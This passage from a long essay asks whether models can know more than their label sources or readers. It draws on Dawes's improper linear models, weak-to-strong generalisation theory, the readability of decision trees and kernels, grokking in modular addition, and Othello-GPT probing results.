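### How much the experts' weights matter

Goldberg and others thought that a linear model extracted an expert's sound policy from their inconsistent judgements. Robyn Dawes saw that beating the expert was not enough to show this. If the model did well because of the expert's policy, it should also beat linear models whose weights have nothing to do with the expert.

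Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model proper if its weights come from fitting the outcome itself, and improper if they come from anywhere else. A model fitted to an expert's judgements is improper in this sense. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan built even cruder ones. For each prediction problem, they put the features on a common scale and decided in which direction each one should count, for example that higher test scores should predict higher grades. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times, and also tried giving every feature the same weight. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

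| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
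| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time, but they did no better overall than random weights, and equal weights beat both. Dawes argues this is because the exact weights hardly matter as long as their signs are right. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

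The experts contributed by knowing which features to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought people were much better at this than at combining the features. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

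In one published exception, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and models of the officers were right about 72%. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were modeled on. This reversal makes the exception less convincing, but it also shows that the result can depend on how the analyst prepares the inputs.

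I think Dawes's random weights undermine any claim that Goldberg's models had uncovered the psychologists' hidden expertise. A model fitted to a psychologist's ratings beats the psychologist, but so does a model built without those ratings, using random weights with the correct sign for each scale.

### When the label source is another model

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model trained on the imperfect labels of a weaker teacher makes fewer errors than that teacher. The name comes from experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. The student often did better than the teacher. Theorists have since reproduced the effect in models simple enough to analyse exactly.

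The psychologists' case doesn't carry over directly to a teacher that is itself a fitted model. A tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on two days, and a model fitted to the ratings can average out those inconsistencies. A fitted teacher gives the same answer to the same case every time, so its errors are all in its weights. By the arithmetic above, a least-squares student with the same features and enough labels copies those weights, including the errors. To do better than its teacher, the student needs something that stops it from copying everything, or information from another source.

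**Ridge regression** supplies a limit on copying. It chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

so a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. This helps when there are many features for the number of examples, because noise in the labels then makes the fitted weights too large on average. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a teacher that learns from noisy true labels and a student that learns only from the teacher's predictions on fresh cases.

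Take 500 features, 2,000 examples and noise with a variance of 1, the sizes in one of their simulations, and let the squares of the true weights add up to 1. A teacher with no penalty has an average squared error of about 0.33 beyond the noise, all of it from noise in its weights. A student with plenty of the teacher's labels and λ = 1/3 ends up with three quarters of each of the teacher's weights. It loses a quarter of every true weight but also a quarter of the noise, and its error is

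(1/4)² × 1 + (3/4)² × 0.33 ≈ 0.25.

The student beat its teacher by correcting the trainer's mistake in setting the teacher's penalty. With the best penalty, the teacher's error would have been about 0.24, and Moniri and Hassani prove that no ridge student could then improve on it. A ridge student also can't improve on a teacher whose penalty was too large. The teacher's labels alone don't show whether its penalty was too small or too large. To choose the student's penalty, the trainer needs some idea of how noisy the original data were, or a few true answers to check against, so in this case part of what the student "knows" comes from the trainer.

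Their second mechanism lets a student beat even a teacher with the best penalty. The student's penalty is lighter on some combinations of features than on others, as if earlier training on related tasks had shown which combinations tend to matter. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the favoured combination and the true weights. In their simulations, the student never beat the teacher when this correlation was zero, but did for some values of λ when it was high enough.

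The third mechanism requires a nonlinear network and a task with an easy part and a hard part. Moniri and Hassani compare such a task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning. The teacher can learn only the easy part from its data. The student already has the hard part from earlier training and learns the easy part from the teacher's labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one training step the student's hidden layer responds to both parts, although much more training on the teacher's labels could make it lose the hard part.

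### Random features and early stopping

A **random-feature network** has a hidden layer whose weights a computer draws at random and never changes. Its output is

f(x) = a₁·σ(u₁·x) + … + aₘ·σ(uₘ·x),

where the u's are the random weights and σ is a fixed operation such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training sets only the a's, so this is linear regression on m features that nobody chose.

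In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher with few hidden units on true answers until it was as accurate as its size allowed. They trained a student with far more units on the teacher's answers alone, and stopped its training early. The student's error can be as low as roughly the teacher's error to the power 1.49 when the units replace negative totals with zero, and to the power 2 when they are purely linear. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

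Some geometry shows where an exponent of 2 could come from. If the teacher's error is 0.1, measured as a share of the target's variance, and the teacher is the best fit its units allow, then its output is 0.9 times the target plus a spurious pattern, unrelated to the target, with a variance of 0.09. The missing tenth of the target contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the spurious pattern contributes 0.09. A student that copied the first part and none of the second would have an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's.

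Early stopping works because a wide network learns some patterns much faster than others. It picks up broad, smooth patterns early and intricate ones late, and much of the teacher's spurious output is intricate. In a simplified version, suppose that the student learns the target a hundred times faster than the spurious pattern:

| Training time | Share of the teacher's correct part learned | Share of the spurious part learned | Student's error |
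|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

At time 10 the student's error is about a ninth of the teacher's. If training continues, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and ends up no better than the teacher. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a student that also trains its hidden layer. With plenty of data, that student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo the gain.

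Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that an infinitely wide student can achieve the full quadratic gain even when its units replace negative totals with zero. Their result for this case assumes that the random features behave like normally distributed ones when there are many inputs, and their simulations closely matched the formulas. The result also requires a target with a single degree of intricacy and a teacher with enough units to learn it. If the target mixes smooth and intricate parts, the best stopping time for one part may be wrong for another, and the gain can be smaller.

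They also proved that the student's error in their formulas is at least the square of the teacher's. This allows a proportionally larger improvement when the teacher is good. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of 0.0001, but a teacher with an error of 0.9, which has learned almost nothing, can't have a student with an error below 0.81. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar limit, three quarters of the square, for a broad class of students. Their limit holds even if earlier training has given the student better features, but not if the student's trained weights contain some of the answer from the start.

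A ridge penalty, like early stopping, can keep a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that with this penalty, the student's error can even follow a better scaling law than the teacher's, so the student's advantage grows with scale. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed both the penalty and early stopping, and gave teacher and student the same features and training rule. The student could still outperform the teacher if it had the right number of labels.

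With fewer labels than features, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. The student therefore keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that its own examples cover. It misses too much of the truth if it has too few labels, but picks up the teacher's noise if it has too many. Once there are as many labels as features, the student is an exact copy of the teacher. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more random features than the teacher, the amount of the teacher's error it inherited depended on the number of labels or features, whichever was smaller. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

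This is the opposite of what happens with human labellers who make fresh slips. There, every additional label helps to average the slips away.

### New knowledge or less noise

According to Medvedev and colleagues, their student's gain comes "exactly from improvement along the noise directions". The formulas in Oliveira and Paquette's paper support the stronger conclusion that a student that learns from one teacher can at best match the average of many such teachers, each trained with its own random hidden layer. The paper's lower bound on the student's error is exactly the error of this average. Averaging cancels the spurious patterns, which differ between teachers, but doesn't recover the part of the target that they all miss.

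Goldberg's data show a similar pattern. The typical model, at 0.31, beat the typical psychologist but not the averaged judgments of all 29 psychologists, at 0.35. The chess network that beat the players it learned from also owed much of its advantage to filtering out individual blunders.

Averaging out errors can produce knowledge. Astronomers who average a hundred rough measurements of a star's position learn where the star is, even though no single measurement was right. If better prediction is enough to count as knowing more, the model of a psychologist likewise knows more than the psychologist. A committee of psychologists would know more still, but that is no objection, since most patients don't have access to one. A lower error rate is not enough, however, to show that the model has found something its label source lacked altogether.

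To test whether a student model has done more than average out a labeller's random slips, researchers can have each labeller rate the same cases several times, far enough apart to forget the earlier answers, and average the ratings. Random slips shrink with more repetitions, but consistent mistakes remain. A student that beats a single rating but only ties with the average has removed random slips. If it clearly beats the average on held-out cases, it must have corrected some of the labeller's consistent mistakes.

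Experimenters could also plant a mistake by teaching the labellers to overrate one feature. They would then train the student on the resulting labels and test it on cases where that feature gives the wrong answer. A plain regression will repeat the mistake. If a more elaborate student avoids it, the experimenters can train a second student on the same labels but without the first one's earlier training or special penalty. If the second student repeats the mistake, the correction came from that training or penalty. A model with randomly chosen weights, like Dawes's, would be a useful third comparison, because it shows how well a student could do if it learned from the labels only whether each feature should raise or lower the prediction.

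Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism should pass the first of these tests. None of the teachers can learn the hard part of the task, so no average of them contains it, however many are included. The student does know the hard part, but it learned it from earlier data. Whether anyone already knew it therefore depends on where those data came from, and can't be determined from the teacher's labels.

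## Can a model that is open to reading know more than its reader? Trees and kernels

A statistician who reads a fitted line's slope and intercept can forecast as well as the line. If the same were true of every model whose parameters people can print out and follow, only models too large to read could contain knowledge their trainers lack. Decision trees and rules are a good test of this, because each step is a plain question about the case.

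*Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. One set came from a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from descriptions of diseased plants with known diagnoses. On more than 300 other plants, the program's rules put the right disease first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules. According to Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, the expert understood some of the program's rules and decided to use them in teaching.

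The program beat the rules that the pathologist had written down, but those rules may be worse than the pathologist's own diagnoses. Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) points out that a company hires a spectroscopist to interpret spectra, not to explain how it is done. So the program's rules may describe something that the pathologist could already do but couldn't put into words. In either case, the pathologist could learn the rules by reading them and pass them on, so the program did not keep its lead.

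### Correct trees that experts couldn't follow

Chess endgames allow a stricter test. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer can work out the result of every legal position, so researchers can check a tree against every case instead of a held-out sample.

Ross Quinlan's tree-growing program ID3 produced a tree for one chess endgame that was right about every position. Chess experts could read each of its tests but could not understand the tree as a whole. Gaines quotes Donald Michie, who described their experience as "just a total blackout". Michie and Quinlan both concluded that such a tree doesn't qualify as knowledge, which fits the view that only people know things. Someone who judges knowledge by predictions would say that the tree knew the endgame and the experts failed to learn it.

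A reader who understands every rule may not know what follows from the rules. A child can learn in an afternoon how the chess pieces move. Those rules determine who wins every endgame, but working out the results takes a great deal of calculation.

Shapiro studied an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's move. White wins 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this ending. Chess experts helped divide the problem into nine smaller ones, such as whether Black gains time by giving check, and the algorithm ID3 built a small decision tree for each. After corrections, the nine trees together classified every position correctly.

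Shapiro then gave ID3 the same 36 features of the position without the division into smaller problems. It grew 50 different trees, which were also correct about every position:

| | Nine linked trees | Single trees |
|---|---|---|
| Positions classified correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Tests and answers in total | 108 | About 96 on average |
| Examples needed | 61 | About 170 |
| Shapiro's verdict | Readable | Unreadable |

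The unreadable trees were slightly smaller, so size doesn't explain the difference. Most of the small trees are chains, in which one answer to each question settles the case and the other leads to the next question. Shapiro concluded that people can follow a tree if it is a chain of no more than about seven questions. But Shapiro didn't test this on any readers, and the experts were bound to recognise divisions they had helped to make.

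Those divisions into smaller problems also supplied 84% of the information in the finished solution, by Shapiro's estimate. When Shapiro trained single trees on the 61 examples that had been enough for the nine linked ones, they were right about only 72% of positions on average, while answering "won" every time would score 62%. So when a reader finds the nine trees easy to understand, part of what they are understanding is knowledge the experts supplied.

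Shapiro still learned from the work, having begun with no knowledge of this ending. After four weeks, before any chess specialist had joined the project, the trees were wrong about fewer than 1% of positions. Shapiro could later discuss the ending on equal terms with Danny Kopec, a US national master. We can't tell how much Shapiro learned from reading the trees and how much from weeks of choosing examples for them.

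A correct tree can also give its reader the wrong reason for a result. The experts had supplied a test for checkmate, but ID3 left it out because other tests covered the same positions. The trees correctly classified two positions where White is already checkmated as "not won", but they used tests about delays to the pawn's promotion. A student who followed the explanation would get the result right but misunderstand the position.

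### The same rule in a more readable form

People can write unreadable rules too. In 1977, Don Beal wrote a table of 48 rules for the simpler ending of king and pawn against king. The table was correct but, according to Shapiro, completely opaque to human readers.

How a rule is written can matter as much as the rule itself. ID3 grew a tree with 20 leaves for 647 cases of rook against knight, and explaining the leaves one by one would be tedious. Gaines's program rewrote the tree as a default with exceptions, a version that gives the same answers and that a person could remember. The knight's side is safe unless the king, rook and knight are in line, the rook bears on both the others, and certain distances between the pieces favor the attacker. The default covers 613 of the cases and the exceptions cover 34.

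Gaines also produced a compact set of exceptions for Shapiro's ending. The program used the features the experts had chosen, but not their division of the ending into smaller problems. The "total blackout" may therefore have come partly from the tree form, because a tree often has to repeat the same tests on several branches. Like Shapiro, Gaines judged readability without testing readers.

### A test with readers

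Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether a program could reach the highest of Michie's three grades of machine learning, in which people learn from what the machine has learned. They took the relation "grandparent", disguised it as a fact about invented chemicals, and gave a program called Metagol a few examples that fitted the relation and a few that didn't. Metagol found the rules that define it.

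The participants were 43 cognitive science students who had studied logic programming. Muggleton and colleagues randomly assigned 22 of them to study the examples, try to state the rule and answer seven questions about new cases. The other 21, the control group, did an unrelated task. Both groups then read Metagol's rules and answered seven questions.

Only one of the 22 students worked out the rule from the examples. The other 21 raised their average score from 1.76 to 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules. The control group averaged 4.33 after reading them, not significantly lower, so practice on the earlier questions can't explain most of the rise.

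The fairest comparison is between the first group's score before reading the rules and the control group's score after reading them. We should also put back the student who found the rule and got full marks, since the control group may have included someone equally able. The averages are then about 2.0 and 4.3, a gap of more than three standard errors. So the students could use the rule after reading it, even though almost none of them could find it on their own.

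The experimenters already knew the rule, and the students knew it by its ordinary name. So the result shows that people can learn from a program's rules, but not that the program had discovered anything. In the paper's other experiment, the rules stayed on the screen while students answered. If they did here too, some students may have followed the rules without learning them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

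Some rules are easy to read but misleading to anyone who doesn't know where the data came from. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One method produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

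In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. It would be dangerous to treat them at home because of that lower death rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 15% would die at home. A model trained on the records correctly learns 5%, and this prediction holds on held-out records from the same hospitals. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, three times as many patients with asthma will die, because the model predicts how often they die with the care they usually get, and the hospital needs to know how often they would die at home.

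The model showed the pattern in the death rates, and doctors explained the pattern and warned that it would disappear if hospitals changed the treatment. The doctors may also have learned something from the model, since they could have known that these patients went to intensive care without knowing that the care more than made up for the added danger of asthma. So the model could contain a fact that its readers lacked, but using that fact safely required something the readers knew.

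The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.77. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. It had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected for that, but they had no way to look for similar patterns that nobody had thought of.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate score for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so that doctors can view each score as a graph. The model contained the asthma pattern and similar ones for chronic lung disease and heart disease. A doctor who recognises that a graph is wrong can remove or redraw it, but could easily miss a false pattern that looked medically plausible.

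### From one tree to a forest

A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees. The computer trains each tree on a random sample of the records and chooses each of its tests from a random subset of the columns, so that the trees make different mistakes.

Each tree is still a series of plain questions. But a model with 500 trees of 200 leaves each has 100,000 leaves to read. At ten seconds a leaf, that would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

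The reader would then know 500 rules that partly contradict one another, but would still have to work out what their average does. Two trees with 200 leaves each can sort cases into as many as 40,000 groups, and three trees into 8 million. Many of these groups would be empty, but a single tree that gave the same predictions as the forest would usually be far too large to read. A person can therefore read every tree in a forest and still be unable to say what the forest has learned.

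Summaries of a forest can help, but they can also miss what it has learned. Suppose a forest had somehow learned the planted rule y = x1·x2 perfectly. One common summary plots the forest's average prediction as a single input changes. The plots for x1 and x2 would both be flat, since neither input predicts the answer alone. Another summary shuffles one column at a time and records how much accuracy falls. This would identify x1 and x2 but wouldn't show how they combine. A reader who knew which two columns mattered could then find the rule quickly by running the forest on their four combinations.

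### What a kernel method contains

A kernel method has no tests or leaves. Its prediction for a new case x is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

where the xᵢ are the stored training cases, k is the measure of similarity, or kernel, and the αᵢ are weights that the computer fits. In kernel ridge regression, the weights are

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is the table of similarities between the training cases, y is the list of their answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the ridge penalty. The trainer chooses the kernel before training and it doesn't change, so the finished model consists of weighted training examples and a fixed way of comparing things with them. A random-feature network with enough hidden units behaves in almost the same way.

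The planted rule shows what a reader would see. Take only the two relevant inputs, and let the similarity of two cases be the square of their dot product:

k(x, z) = (x1·z1 + x2·z2)².

This is 4 if the two cases are the same or exactly opposite, and 0 otherwise. Trained on the four possible cases with a negligible penalty, the model is:

| Stored case | Answer | Weight α | Similarity to (+1, +1) | Contribution |
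|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1/8 | 4 | +1/2 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | −1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | +1 | +1/8 | 4 | +1/2 |

The contributions add up to +1, the right answer for (+1, +1), and the model gets the other three cases right too. But each weight is the stored answer divided by 8, so someone who read the weights would learn nothing that wasn't already in the records.

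If we multiply out the square and add the four terms, we get the rule, f(x) = x1·x2. With all 22 columns and a thousand records, the stored form of the model has 1,000 weights and 22,000 input values. The expanded form has a constant and 231 weights on pairwise products, with a weight of about 1 on x1·x2 and about 0 on the rest. A reader could find the rule almost at once in the expanded form, but might never find it in the stored form.

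Many popular kernels have no such short form. The Gaussian kernel, for example, makes similarity fall off smoothly with distance and corresponds to infinitely many products. A reader can still ask which stored cases contributed most to a prediction, as a doctor might ask which past patients a new one resembles. The answer explains that one prediction but doesn't give a rule for the next patient. Because the kernel is fixed, the model also can't learn which features make two cases alike.

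### Kernels that learn what to compare

Recursive feature machines can. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues describe these kernel methods in *Mechanism for Feature Learning in Neural Networks and Backpropagation-Free Machine Learning Models* (2024). The kernel includes a table of numbers, M, that determines how much each direction in the inputs counts towards similarity. At first all directions count equally. The computer fits the model, measures how steeply its predictions change with each input, and replaces M with

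M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the list of slopes at training case i and n is the number of cases. It then fits the model again with the new M and repeats the process. Directions that affect the predictions count for more in each round, while the others fade.

If a model has learned y = x1·x2 exactly, its slope is x2 in the first input, x1 in the second and 0 in the others. When M is averaged over the four combinations of x1 and x2, its first two diagonal entries are 1 and all its other entries are 0.

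Learning M can greatly reduce the number of records needed. Suppose there are only 100 records of the 22 columns. Fitting the squared kernel then means setting weights on 231 products from only 100 answers. The smallest weights that fit put about 0.43 on the right product and spread the rest over the wrong ones. The average squared error on new cases is about 0.57, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. But the first two diagonal entries of M are already about 0.2, while the other twenty are about 0.02. By a standard approximation, refitting with this M brings the error below 0.01.

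A recursive feature machine has no hidden layers, yet training determines what its similarity measure picks out, and the trainer need not have suspected that the first two columns mattered. This counts against the view that hidden knowledge begins with hidden layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the table of average slopes in trained neural networks closely resembled one computed from the networks' weights, which suggests that the two kinds of model find important directions in similar ways.

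In this example M is easy to read because two of its 22 diagonal entries stand out. The reader can tell from them which two inputs to examine, but not how those inputs combine. For a photograph with 10,000 pixels, M would have 100 million entries, and a person would need to turn it into pictures to make sense of it.

### Measuring how long reading takes

A model that is "open to reading" can therefore be anything from a four-leaf tree to a forest that takes weeks to read. One could make the comparison precise by planting a rule in the data, training a model until it predicts almost perfectly, and timing how long a competent reader takes to extract the rule. Muggleton and colleagues defined a related quantity, inspection time, as the average time people spend studying a program before they apply it.

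The readers should know how that kind of model works but not have seen the data. Each gets a printout and a calculator but can't run the model. The clock stops when a reader writes down a rule that gets at least 95% of new cases right. Some readers will never finish, so the experimenters set a limit of, say, eight hours and report the median time and the share of readers who reached the limit.

Speed alone would be a misleading measure of understanding. In the first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, students who took longer tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), so a long time was often a sign of confusion. The length of a rule is also a poor substitute for timing people. The definition of "great-grandparent" took up to eight lines and the definition of "ancestor" at most four, but 54 of the 78 students correctly named "great-grandparent" and only 32 correctly named "ancestor".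 "Ancestor" is probably harder because its definition refers to itself.

Readers might also guess the planted rule, since experimenters tend to plant simple ones. To prevent this, experimenters could draw each reader's rule at random from a long list. A control group could work from the original records, which would show whether reading the model saves time.

The result depends on how the experimenters print the model. The kernel method with 231 visible products and the same method with 1,000 weighted records make identical predictions, but one might take a minute to read and the other all day. The fairest figure is the reading time for the most readable form anyone has found. That time can fall as people invent better forms, so a model that is unreadable today may become readable without any change to its parameters.

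How long is too long to find a pattern depends on who needs to read the model. A hospital might give its doctors a week to look for patterns like the asthma one before using a model on patients. If doctors in a trial usually needed a month to find planted patterns of that kind, the hospital's doctors could miss one in the model even though the hospital could print out every parameter.

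## Must the model compute and use the fact? Small networks

A model that predicts well may have computed some fact about its task, or it may have learned shortcuts that mostly give the same answers. Someone who can't follow how the model works can't tell which. If knowing only requires predicting well, the difference doesn't matter. On a stricter view, a model knows a fact only if some quantity inside it represents that fact and drives its output. Small networks trained on arithmetic or board games are good for testing this, because researchers already have the right answers and can compare a network's internal values with them.

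### Learning the rule long after the examples

To add two numbers modulo 97, we add them and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more. A table of all such sums has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table like this, for addition and several other operations, and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

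A transformer trained on half of a division table got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by about a million. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. Trainers who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

For some operations the improvement never came. With x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised up to 95% of the table but still couldn't fill in the rest. The trainers knew a simple rule behind the data, but Power and colleagues write that the data is "effectively random" to such a network.

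Grokking, or late success on held-out cases, doesn't require a hidden layer. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are close relatives of kernel methods. Grokking is therefore weak evidence about what is happening inside a model.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

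Its method resembles reading a clock, which adds modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 10/12 of a turn plus 3/12 of a turn is a full turn and 1/12 more. The network also treats numbers as angles. For some whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. It then combines them using the identity

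cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because whole turns make no difference.

One frequency doesn't separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer's total score is 5 and the total for the answer that is 8 too high is about 1.4.

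Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means removing part of a network's calculation and measuring how its performance changes. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the hidden layer's values, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each. The loss is the penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, and a network that gave every answer the same probability would have a loss of 4.73:

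| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas in sines and cosines | 3% higher |
| Keep only the ten directions | 50% lower |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than blind guessing. Keeping only those directions made it do slightly better than the intact network, so the rest of the hidden layer's output was mostly noise. This is strong evidence that the network computes these quantities and that its answers depend on them, which meets the "use" condition.

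The network also began using the method before its answers showed it. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and found that the network began to rely on them after about 1,400 passes. Its performance on held-out problems improved sharply only after about 9,400 passes, as a penalty on large weights gradually removed the memorised answers.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) studied networks trained on sums modulo 97 with 30% of the labels wrong. The networks got only 0.4% of held-out sums right, compared with about 1% for guessing, but many of their weights still roughly followed waves. Swaroop read off each wave's frequency and position and replaced the weights with perfect waves. The resulting networks were right 95.8% of the time. The same procedure did not produce this result when applied to random weights.

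The original networks would show no knowledge of addition in a forecasting contest. Their weights contained most of a correct method, but it had almost no effect on their answers. Swaroop could recover it only by knowing what shape the waves should have. I would not call this knowledge on the stricter view, because the networks couldn't use it.

### The answers and the method

Nanda and colleagues could work out any sum modulo 113, so their network had no answers that they lacked, but it did have a method that nobody had given it. The method uses trigonometric identities that are centuries old, but the trainers had to analyze the network's internals to discover that it used them. The network's advantage over its trainers was therefore this method, which is closer to a skill than to a fact. The method was latent knowledge until they worked it out, since most readers could not have identified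 it from the answers or a printout of the weights.

The trainers also knew which operation produced the table, which such a network can't know. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying the numbers 1 to 96 modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, apart from the names of the symbols. A network that sees only arbitrary symbols can therefore fill in every missing entry without knowing whether the entries are sums or products.

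A different trainer might have only the incomplete table and not know which operation produced it. Unlike that trainer, the network would know both the missing answers and the method.

### Does the network really work like a clock?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, disputed part of the clock account. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and argued that some use a different method. A "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all lie on one line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 6 modulo 12. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

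This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, each of which fails on different pairs of numbers, it got 91.4% right. A clock network with three circles got every sum right. Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which method it learned.

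Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two methods. They compared hundreds of trained networks and examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. The early layers of both kinds arranged the sums in nearly the same way, as a pizza. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

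In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), much the same team describes a single strategy behind all these networks. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. 113 is prime, so it has no factors like 7 and 13, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates that look alike. At frequency 14, these are numbers 8 apart. A few frequencies together leave only one candidate.

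According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the original account described the hidden units' inputs and outputs, but not how the units turned one into the other. In the pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each hidden unit contributes something like one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

Later work has supported the circles more than the clock. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports interventions showing that a recurrent network relies on the same kind of frequencies. Ablation correctly identified which quantities the networks use but was a less reliable guide to how they combine them. Researchers can therefore know that a network computes a fact and still be wrong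 about how it does so.

### A board that the network never saw

In modular addition, the network's inputs contain everything it needs for one answer, whereas legal moves in a board game depend on a position that changes throughout the game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

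Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3, D6". It never saw a board or a rule, and each square was just one of 60 symbols. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. They then trained probes to read from the network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white:

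| Training | Illegal top choices | Lowest error, linear probes | Lowest error, nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

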